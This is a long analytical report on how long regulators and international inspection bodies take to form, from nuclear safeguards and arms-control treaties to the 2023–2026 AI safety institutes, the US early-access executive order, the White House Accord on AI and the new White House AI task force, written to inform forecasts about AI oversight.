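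The treaty also gave reluctant states a practical reason to join. It barred members from supplying nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless the material was under safeguards. As Fischer explains, the United States could not lawfully keep fuelling Belgian, Italian and West German reactors until those countries ratified the treaty and accepted comprehensive safeguards. They ratified it in 1975, and Japan ratified it in 1976.

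West Germany and Japan used their bargaining power to limit inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their companies feared industrial espionage, and their British, French and American competitors would not be inspected under it. The 1971 system therefore covered only plants that a government had declared, and inspectors normally saw only agreed points within them. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq, a member of the treaty since 1969, had been running a large weapons programme that inspectors had not detected. In 1997 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved an additional agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared activities in countries that accept it.

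| What the agency could do | Year | Years after Eisenhower's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Exist in law | 1957 | 4 |
| Carry out a first inspection | 1962 | 9 |
| Apply safeguards to all declared material in a member of the 1968 treaty | 1971 | 18 |
| Look for undeclared activities, where a state agreed | 1997 | 44 |

Fourteen years therefore separate the agency's existence from its ability to inspect a whole national industry.

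### Bodies that exist but cannot inspect

The organisation for the nuclear test-ban treaty is working but has not been empowered in thirty years. Its preparatory commission in Vienna has had staff, a budget and a worldwide network of sensors since the late 1990s, and the network has detected North Korea's nuclear tests. But the commission cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected explosion, because the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force.

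The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force only three years after governments first signed it, and it had no inspectorate. The Soviet Union was a party to it while running Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that lasted from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. The outside world learned of the programme from defectors.

Governments then spent a decade discussing verification, until the United States rejected the draft rules in 2001. According to *Governing dual-use technologies*, the United States feared that inspections would expose companies' secrets and doubted that they would catch a determined cheat. The convention acquired a support unit with three full-time staff in 2006, but it still has no inspectors.

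Civil aviation is a milder case. ICAO's council adopted international rules of the air in April 1948, a year after the organisation's founding treaty entered into force. Siegele's *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order* therefore seems to be wrong in saying that ICAO held decades of discussions before it began to set air-traffic rules. ICAO did take decades to require checks on whether governments followed its standards. It made its safety audits of member states compulsory only in 1999.

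*Governing dual-use technologies* compares the atomic energy agency, the START treaties, the chemical weapons body, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that coordinates export controls. It examines the purpose, powers, decision-making and known breaches of each, but not how long each took to set up. It concludes that agreements need strong verification and predicts that any agreement on AI will need it too. It also finds that such bodies tend to reserve influence for the most technologically advanced states and to offer members technical help to encourage them to join. They usually rely on others to punish breaches, often the UN Security Council, where a veto can block action.

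The contrast with the Biological Weapons Convention supports the conclusion about verification, but the other cases support it less clearly. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, before inspectors had found it. The chemical weapons body suspended some of Syria's rights as a member in 2021, and *Governing dual-use technologies* still describes the case as largely unresolved. Inspection powers can also lapse. The United States and Russia paused on-site inspections under New START in March 2020 because of COVID-19, after about nine years of inspecting each other. The inspections never resumed, because Russia refused to reschedule them and then suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. A forecast that an international inspectorate will be working in 2041 therefore has to allow for the possibility that one starts in the 2030s and stops before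 2041.

### What made some arrangements quick and others slow

The bodies that formed fastest built on existing organisations. In November 2008, two months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, G20 leaders called for the expansion of the Financial Stability Forum, a group of financial officials formed in 1999. In April 2009 they turned it into the Financial Stability Board, with more members and a broader mandate. They needed no treaty because the board cannot compel anyone. Two existing UN organisations set up the IPCC by their own decisions, and it has no power over governments either.

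Existing arrangements can also help where a treaty is necessary. Governments signed a framework convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. They agreed on the Montreal Protocol 28 months after that report. ICAO had a predecessor, the International Commission for Air Navigation, which had set technical rules since 1922, and governments and airlines shared an interest in safe international routes. A provisional body began work in 1945, while states were still ratifying ICAO's founding treaty.

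A treaty with few parties can still take a long time. START I and New START each had only two sides, yet START I took 12 years and New START took two. The collapse of the Soviet Union explains part of the difference, because it delayed START I after signature. START I was also much more intrusive, with inspectors permanently stationed at certain missile plants to check every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. New START dropped that requirement, and its negotiators could draw on about fifteen years of mutual inspections.

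Negotiating intrusive inspections also slowed the chemical weapons talks, which lasted more than a decade. Under the treaty, a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at about 12 hours' notice, and the accused state may not refuse. No government requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. Routine inspections began within weeks after the treaty took effect, much sooner than the atomic energy agency's did, because negotiators had settled the rules in advance.

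The rules for entry into force explain much of the delay after signature:

| Treaty | Ratifications required | Time from signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy agency's statute | 18, including any three of five leading nuclear countries | 9 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The US, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | 20 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 | 4 years and 3 months |
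| Nuclear test-ban treaty | All of 44 named states | Over 30 years so far |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty could not take effect until three named states ratified it, but this did little harm because all three had sponsored the text. The test-ban treaty required ratification by 44 named states, so any of them could block it, including some that had opposed it from the start. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, after which nine of the 44 were not parties to the treaty.

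A lower threshold can also leave major powers outside a treaty. France and China had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force, and both stayed out until the early 1990s. States negotiating a treaty on advanced AI would face the same choice between starting early with only one of the United States and China and waiting for both.

### Does the nuclear comparison apply to AI?

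Five of the eleven cases concern nuclear weapons or nuclear energy. If AI is too different from these technologies, much of this evidence loses its value. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* replies to three common criticisms of the comparison.

Training an AI model takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, which the paper argues would give inspectors something to count. It accepts the criticism that a finished model, as intangible software, would not. It projects that by 2030 the largest training runs could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 did, along with five gigawatts of power. The equipment is also easier to trace than nuclear goods in one respect, because fewer companies make it. Many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between six and 59 for each of the sensitive nuclear items on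 one international control list.

This is a good reply as long as the most capable models need giant data centres. The paper says its proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed that need. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can copy them, and inspecting the data centre can't prevent that. Hatz notes that such copying has no direct nuclear parallel.

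Several works in Hatz's review object that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology at first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* doesn't answer this directly, but it argues that international rules could focus on five to ten very large companies. That would make inspection manageable, but the companies might not accept it. Commercial worries in West Germany and Japan narrowed the nuclear safeguards of 1971, and the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against biological weapons inspections in the 1990s. AI companies have at least as much to hide from competitors, and they hold a larger share of the relevant expertise.

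Critics also point out that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, while nobody doubted the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* replies that the leading states already accept that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models will supply better evidence. This may be optimistic, since governments can interpret the same test results differently. But the objection also overstates what agreement about danger achieved, since the Baruch Plan failed in 1946, when the danger was plain to everyone. Progress came later, once the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a shared American and Chinese interest in keeping the most dangerous systems away from third parties.

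The last criticism is that the atomic energy agency failed and should not be copied. The paper responds that most assessments judge it remarkably successful, and that membership has grown to 178 states. Membership is a weak test, because joining does not by itself oblige a state to accept inspections. The history above supports a narrower defence, that the agency became useful slowly and gained stronger powers after it missed Iraq's programme.

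The hardest part of using this comparison for a forecast is choosing where AI stands in the nuclear chronology. If the calls for an international AI agency in mid-2023 correspond to Eisenhower's speech, then at the nuclear pace the agency would exist in early 2027, make its first inspection in about 2032 and have comprehensive inspections by 2041. If those calls correspond to the Baruch Plan, the dates become 2034, 2039 and 2048. The faster schedule already looks doubtful, because at the point equivalent to December 2026, the nuclear agency's statute had been open for ratification for eight months and was only weeks from entering into force.

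## What research says makes governments create agencies sooner or later

Earlier regulators and treaties took anywhere from weeks to decades to appear, and political scientists have several explanations for the difference. Most rest on case studies of laws that passed, so they are better at explaining when past bodies appeared than at predicting the next one. They are still useful in forecasting because some of the conditions they identify can be checked in advance, such as whether a detailed bill already exists.

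### How attention turns into law

The American political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that laws pass when three largely separate processes meet. Officials come to see some condition as a problem. Specialists work out proposals, often for years and with no particular crisis in mind. Elections and the public mood change what politicians will support. A *policy window* opens when a new problem or a political change makes officials receptive. Someone with a proposal ready must then present it as a solution to the problem before attention moves elsewhere.

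Kingdon based his theory of policy windows on 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government, conducted between 1976 and 1979, and on 23 case studies in health and transport. The theory's weakness is that a window is easiest to recognise after a law has passed. If a crisis leads to nothing, a supporter of the theory can always reply that political conditions were unfavourable or that nobody had a proposal ready.

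In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones traced press coverage and congressional hearings on nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and other subjects over several decades. They found that a small group of officials, companies and friendly legislators typically controls a policy for years, helped by a favourable public image of the industry. Eventually critics change that image or find another committee, court or level of government that will listen to them. Policy then changes quickly and settles again. Baumgartner and Jones later found a similar pattern in US federal budgets, where most yearly changes are tiny and a few are very large.

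If governments create agencies mainly when a political window opens, a constant annual rate describes the pattern poorly. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a founding is 2 per cent in a quiet year and 30 per cent in a year with an open window. Fifteen quiet years give a 26 per cent chance of at least one founding, but replacing two of them with open years raises it to 62 per cent. Most of the uncertainty is then about whether a window will open.

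Baumgartner and Jones also found that institutions can arise from enthusiasm as well as alarm. A wave of optimism about a technology tends to produce bodies that promote it, and these can outlast the optimism. One example is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He concluded that these triggering events, which he calls focusing events, reliably attract attention but lead to new policy mainly when an organised group is ready to use them. Earthquake scientists and engineers had long pressed for a national programme to reduce earthquake damage. No comparable group pressed for action on hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief.

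A disaster can help a stalled bill pass. Congress had argued over oil spill liability for more than a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. The spill probably mattered more than Congress's earlier work on the issue, since that work alone had failed for so long to produce a law.

### The 1938 drug law: a bill that was already waiting

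In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin write that scholars commonly say new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. In this account, a dramatic event angers the public and elected officials respond with rules. The main rival account, capture theory, holds that industries obtain the regulation that suits them. The US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 is a standard example of a law prompted by tragedy, but its history is more complicated.

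*The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, by Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the original bill, describes the five-year campaign to pass the law. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the bill on 12 June 1933, more than four years before the sulfanilamide deaths. Makers of patent medicines then fought the government's power to seize their products in many places at once. Apple growers, who worried about limits on pesticide residues, wanted courts to be able to overturn the regulations.

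The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep its control over advertising. In June 1936 the House voted 190 to 70 against a compromise that would have given the Food and Drug Administration part of that control, and the bill failed in that Congress. An existing regulator can therefore delay a law that would reduce its powers, even when most people involved expect one to pass.

The deaths in 1937 exposed a gap in the bill. Officials could seize the drug only because its maker had called it an "elixir", a name reserved for solutions containing alcohol. Cavers thinks the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had already passed one of the earlier versions. Copeland introduced a separate bill requiring that new drugs be found safe before they went on sale, and Congress added a similar clause to the main bill.

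Cavers believed that some law would have passed even without public outcry, which some later histories credit with getting the whole bill through Congress. He wrote that the public barely knew of the bill. *The New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page only once in five years, and consumer organisations were still asking about its progress five months after it had passed. Opposition also continued after the disaster. In the spring of 1938 a House committee adopted a court-review clause so restrictive that the Secretary of Agriculture said he would rather keep the old law. Negotiators from the two chambers later softened the clause.

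Cavers admits to bias, but these details support his view that the deaths did more to change the law's content than to bring it about. The deaths may also have made the law pass sooner. It passed about a year after the disaster but five years after the first bill, so a forecaster who applies the one-year lag to AI is assuming that somebody has already done the equivalent of four years' work.

### Why similar disasters get different responses

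*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, compares how governments in several countries responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. It finds no standard response. The response depends largely on how officials and interest groups explain the cause of a disaster, and on which institutions already exist.

The Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 is a useful comparison because every government learned of it at the same time. Germany voted within months to close its nuclear plants by 2022. Japan passed a law in June 2012 to create an independent regulator, since its old one belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The United States already had a separate regulator, which ordered safety improvements at existing plants. France kept its reactors and its existing regulator.

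Only Japan, where the accident happened, founded a new regulator, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of damage at home from that of a discredited institution. But the American response suggests that a country with a trusted body will tend to give it more work instead of founding another. After a serious AI incident, a government with a well-regarded evaluation institute might do the same. That would bring binding powers sooner than founding a new agency, but the expanded institute would not count as a new body under some resolution criteria.

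Governments can also reorganise agencies without legislation. About a month after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig exploded in April 2010, the Interior Secretary ordered the break-up of the agency that had supervised offshore drilling, and its successors were created without a new law from Congress.

### What counts of agencies and treaties show

In *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), William Howell and David Lewis analysed 425 US federal agencies set up between 1946 and 1995. Executive action, such as presidential and departmental orders, created more than half of them. Presidents created more agencies this way when Congress found it hard to legislate, and they kept closer control over these agencies than over those Congress had created.

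A divided Congress may therefore delay an AI regulator without delaying every kind of AI body, but the bodies that go ahead are likely to be less durable. In separate work, Lewis found that about 60 per cent of agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997, and that an agency was more likely to end once its political opponents held power. In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), he also found that Congress is more likely to insulate an agency, for example by giving its heads fixed terms, when the majority distrusts the president.

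These data sets leave out proposals that failed, so they cannot supply the annual rate that a forecast needs.

In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012), Christoph Moser and Andrew Rose studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. Talks took longer when more countries took part and when the countries were poorer or less open to trade. The finding about the number of countries probably applies to AI too, but the study is a limited guide because trade negotiators usually do not have to agree on inspections. The START I negotiators did, and their talks lasted nine years with only two sides.

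### How often international organisations die or stop working

Of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39 per cent) had ceased to exist by 2015. This seems to contradict Gray's claim in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026) that international organisations "very rarely die outright".

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. About 100 of the 218 organisations that ended merged with another organisation or were replaced by a successor, as the League of Nations was by the United Nations. Only about a fifth of all 561 ended without a merger or successor. *The Death of Major International Organizations* also finds that major organisations ended at considerably lower rates than minor ones, and identifies only 21 major ones that have ended since 1815.

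For a body founded in the early 2030s, the risk in the first decade matters most. Of the 561 organisations, 47 (about one in twelve) ended within ten years of their founding. Technical and scientific organisations had relatively low death rates. Security organisations had the highest, at least when researchers counted a replaced organisation as a survivor. An AI body that governments treat as a forum for technical standards might therefore last longer than one that depends on a military bargain. Global organisations also outlasted regional ones. Organisations with many members were more likely to survive too, though this may be because successful organisations attract members.

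International organisations shut down most often around the world wars, and closures rose again at the end of the Cold War. *What Kills International Organizations?* also emphasises shocks from outside the organisation. A break between the United States and China could end an AI inspectorate even if the inspectorate worked well.

An organisation's survival is also weak evidence that it works. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018), a study of international economic organisations since 1950, counts an organisation as alive only if it meets at least once a year and makes some progress towards its stated goals. About 52 per cent passed, 10 per cent were effectively dead, and 38 per cent were "zombies", with open offices and some activity but little progress. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, went 18 years without a full meeting until 2012.

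Gray links the difference to an organisation's ability to attract good staff and to make policy without constant interference from its members. The city where it is based affects recruitment. An AI inspectorate would find recruitment especially hard because it would compete with AI companies for the same engineers. Trade bodies are an imperfect comparison, but the figures suggest that having a headquarters and a budget does not prove an institution is working.

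### Attention and existing powers after ChatGPT

AI regulation accelerated before any AI disaster comparable to those that prompted earlier safety laws. An independent analysis published online in 2026 combined a database of world news, Google search data and a hand-made list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. AI events on the list rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's release to 1.00 a month afterwards. If the list covers the whole period, that is roughly 14 events in the first eight years and 37 in the next three.

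Press coverage was most positive in the same period. This fits Baumgartner and Jones's finding that enthusiasm can create institutions, and it counts against the idea that lawmakers respond only to frightening news. When the analysis accounted for search interest, the amount of news coverage did not improve its predictions of regulation. Search interest predicted more positive coverage, but coverage did not predict search interest.

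The tests could not establish whether public attention causes regulation. Public attention, the number of laws and the abilities of AI systems all rose together, and one person's choice of what counts as an event could change the totals. Some of the later events came from work that had begun before ChatGPT was released. The sevenfold increase is good evidence that governments became more active but does little to show why.

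The same analysis compares how quickly governments responded to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. The table below shows those times, recalculated from the official dates, and adds later steps.

| Response | Date | Days after release | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's privacy regulator orders OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data | 30 Mar 2023 | 120 | EU data protection law, applied since 2018 |
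| China publishes draft rules on generative AI | 11 Apr 2023 | 132 | Existing internet and data laws |
| China's final rules take effect | 15 Aug 2023 | 258 | Existing internet and data laws |
| President Biden signs an executive order on AI | 30 Oct 2023 | 334 | Presidential powers, including a 1950 defence production law |
| EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | 8 Dec 2023 | 373 | New law, proposed in April 2021 |
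| The AI Act enters into force | 1 Aug 2024 | 610 | New law |
| The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | 2 Aug 2025 | 976 | New law |

The analysis puts China's draft at about 170 days, which appears to be an error. Its other figures match these dates, but they measure to different stages. The 258 days for China run to when the rules took effect, while the 373 days for the EU run only to a political agreement. If both are measured to when duties for such models began to apply, the EU took 718 days longer than China, not 115.

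According to the analysis, how quickly governments acted depended mainly on the legal powers they already had. Italy's regulator could act alone under a law it already enforced. China had already issued rules on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic images, audio and text. The American order relied partly on the Defense Production Act to demand reports from developers. The EU needed a new statute and had to rewrite part of its draft when general-purpose models became prominent.

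This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Every EU country had a privacy regulator with similar powers when ChatGPT appeared, but only Italy's stopped the service in the spring of 2023. Existing powers make a quick decision possible, but a regulator must also be willing to use them. The four responses also differ in scope, and an order against one company is easier to write than a law covering a whole industry, whatever legal basis each has.

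Governments can act quickly without creating a new institution, as China and Italy did through regulators they already had. *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies* (Kreps, 2024) describes this as the normal pattern in the United States. Kreps argues that Congress seldom passes a new law for a new technology because older statutes often apply, few members have technical training, and voters rarely name technology among the country's main problems. She treats the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as an exception because no existing law covered nuclear weapons.

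If Kreps is right, existing powers lead to an earlier first binding decision but weaken the case for founding a new body. Her argument is less convincing for testing advanced AI models before release, because copyright, privacy and consumer laws were not designed for that. She also wrote in 2024, before the breaches by AI agents in 2026 gave Congress a stronger reason to act.

### Factors that speed or delay a new body

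In the list below, "well supported" means several kinds of evidence agree, "suggestive" means the evidence is limited or has other explanations, and "conjectural" means the argument is reasonable but largely untested.

| Factor | Likely effect | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing agency or legal powers | Speeds the first binding rule | Well supported | Responses to ChatGPT; the Financial Stability Board; staff that new regulators inherited |
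| Ratification rules that let one state block entry into force | Delays a treaty body | Well supported | The nuclear test-ban treaty, compared with treaties that had lower thresholds |
| A detailed proposal already in circulation | Shortens the wait after a trigger | Well supported | Kingdon's interviews; the 1938 drug law; the Oil Pollution Act |
| A triggering event | Speeds founding, but unreliably | Suggestive | Birkland's comparisons; Fukushima; disasters that led to no law |
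| Power to create a body by executive order | Speeds founding and may shorten the body's life | Suggestive | Howell and Lewis's 425 agencies; Lewis on agency survival |
| Public attention without a disaster | Speeds rules | Suggestive | The rise in AI rules after ChatGPT, with inconclusive causal tests |
| Rival agencies defending their territory | Delays founding or narrows powers | Suggestive | The Federal Trade Commission's campaign in the 1930s |
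| Older laws that partly cover the technology | Delays a new regulator | Conjectural | Kreps's argument about Congress |
| Competition between the United States and China | Unclear | Conjectural | Politicians use it to argue both for and against regulation |

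## AI bodies created by executive decision since 2023

Several governments have opened AI evaluation institutes within months of announcing them, because a president or minister can usually create one without a new law. The table below shows how long four of them took to start. "Working" is the date the institute got a leader or formally opened, generally well before it was fully staffed.

| Body | Announced | Working | Wait | Host |
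|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute | 24 Apr 2023 | Chair appointed, 18 Jun 2023 | 55 days | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| US AI Safety Institute | 1 Nov 2023 | Director named, 7 Feb 2024 | 98 days | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | 21 Dec 2023 | Opened, 14 Feb 2024 | 55 days | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
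| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 7 Apr 2024 | Launched, 12 Nov 2024 | 219 days | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |

The median wait was about two and a half months. In the sample of earlier regulators, it took a median of two years to pass a law in response to a disaster, and the new body still had to open after that. All four institutes also began inside an existing department or agency, so they did not have to set up their own offices and payroll.

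The British and American institutes took longer to test a model than to open. Each published its first results about 13 months after its government announced it. The British results, published in May 2024, covered five unnamed models. The American results, published in November 2024, covered an Anthropic model that the two institutes had tested together. The American institute had no access to unreleased models for most of those 13 months. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it only on 29 August 2024, and it published its first results less than three months later. Japan's institute started by publishing a guide to evaluating AI safety in September 2024.

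The institutes' budgets differ widely. Britain gave its taskforce an initial £100 million, and the institute had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024. Canada promised C$50 million over five years. The United States has most of the leading developers, but its centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report from November.

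### New names and new managers

Governments can redirect these bodies as easily as they created them. Britain's Labour government kept the institute its Conservative predecessor had founded, but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In the United States, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but his administration kept the American institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation imposed in the name of national security.

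The centre's core function stayed largely the same after its name changed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In May 2026 it was still testing models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, and it had completed more than 40 assessments. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the new administration's priorities, so all five companies were now giving the centre early access to their models.

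Under the agreements described in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), government evaluators can test a model before and after its release, including in classified facilities. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the model can do without them. Specialists from other agencies can take part through a joint taskforce. CAISI has this deep access despite having no power to demand it, which suggests that voluntary arrangements can work while companies want good relations with the government.

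The centre had more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to take the job. He lost the job after four days. The *Washington Post* reported that White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, then in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. An official said the department had always understood the appointment as temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of NIST became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

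By then the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It had also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's managers to report informally to one of its offices.

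Critics of that arrangement fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, but without published reports, outsiders have little way to tell whether officials have altered or suppressed findings.

A statute would make the centre harder to abolish or repurpose, but it would not prevent changes of director, since presidents also replace the heads of agencies that Congress has created. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has called for making the centre a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

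### The June order on early access

The administration came close to a stricter system in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos preview model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Officials then briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible executive order. According to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* in Tom's Hardware, an early draft would have made government review mandatory, and a later one included a request for 90 days of access.

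A president can issue an executive order quickly, but he can weaken it just as quickly if he changes his mind. On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI. The newsletter *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying that he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead. Twelve days later he signed a voluntary version that cut the access period to 30 days.

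Under the signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies first build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer that has chosen to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government and the developer choose together.

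Whether the framework covers a model depends only on the model's cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although CAISSI might still test it under its own agreements.

The agencies had 60 days to design the framework and met the deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot date the first test under it.

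The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It also notes that the order has no criteria for trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for partners. The extra check would take time and money, though the paper argues that these centres already have the necessary secure facilities and staff.

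Some secrecy about the benchmark is reasonable, because publishing it could show attackers which abilities the government worries about most and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. Neither reason applies to the criteria for choosing partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the government's role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

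### Export controls on two Anthropic models

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary June order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a *Politico* report that Fall, then CAISI's director, was in talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access to the models.

The government was able to restrict a company's most advanced models within days, without a new statute or agency, because Congress had already given the Commerce Department powers over exports. Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT also relied on existing powers.

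The episode also suggests that companies may not cooperate with CAISI purely by choice. The centre cannot compel a developer, but the department it belongs to can. A developer deciding whether to share a model has to consider what else that department might do, which probably makes voluntary testing more effective than the centre's legal powers alone would make it.

Export controls are a poor substitute for a regulator. They exist to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, so the law behind them sets no safety standard for models. Safety was also hard to separate from politics, because in March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and Anthropic was challenging the government in court.

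A forecasting question about whether the US government has made a binding decision on a frontier model would arguably have resolved to yes in June 2026, but not if the question required the decision to come from a body whose task is to oversee AI.

### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* summarises its four layers of control:

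1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the reports of both.

The accord's design comes from corporate finance, where companies accept that managers should not be the only people checking their own work. Mondaq's article argues that it may suit AI better than detailed technical rules, which could soon be out of date and which regulators may lack the knowledge to write. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to the same article, it has no penalties, no supervising agency and no technical standard for the audits, and it does not name the auditors.

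The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, but the companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need to develop standards for auditing internal controls.

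If the companies meet the first deadline, they will have hired auditors about three months after signing, compared with a lead time of about a year and a half under the Illinois audit law. The accord is faster because it leaves the hardest questions open: what the auditors must examine, who may read their reports and what happens if a company fails an audit.

The auditors' independence is also in doubt. Shortly before the signing, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complained that outside assessments of AI systems still came only from vendors that the companies had selected. The accord does not change this, because each signatory hires its own auditor. These auditors are not independent verification organisations in the sense used here, since no government has licensed or recognised them. In November the administration had not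 yet explained how it would monitor whether companies kept their commitments.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026) reports that Trump had promised in September to model an AI force on the Space Force, a military branch from his first term. The new body, a White House task force that Trump set up within weeks, resembles the Space Force mostly in name. Congress created the Space Force by law 18 months after Trump publicly ordered it in June 2018, and it has its own personnel and budget.

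Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, they will review AI risks and how the government learns of breaches and other incidents, then recommend improvements under existing authorities. The restriction to existing authorities suggests that their work is more likely to lead to better use of current powers than to a new regulator.

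The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government's role should be. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) lists AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure among the groups the task force will work with.

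The task force only coordinates and advises, so it is not an oversight body under the strict definition. Its main stated aim is to keep the United States ahead in AI. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". If the task force later took on oversight, it would both promote and regulate AI, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power.

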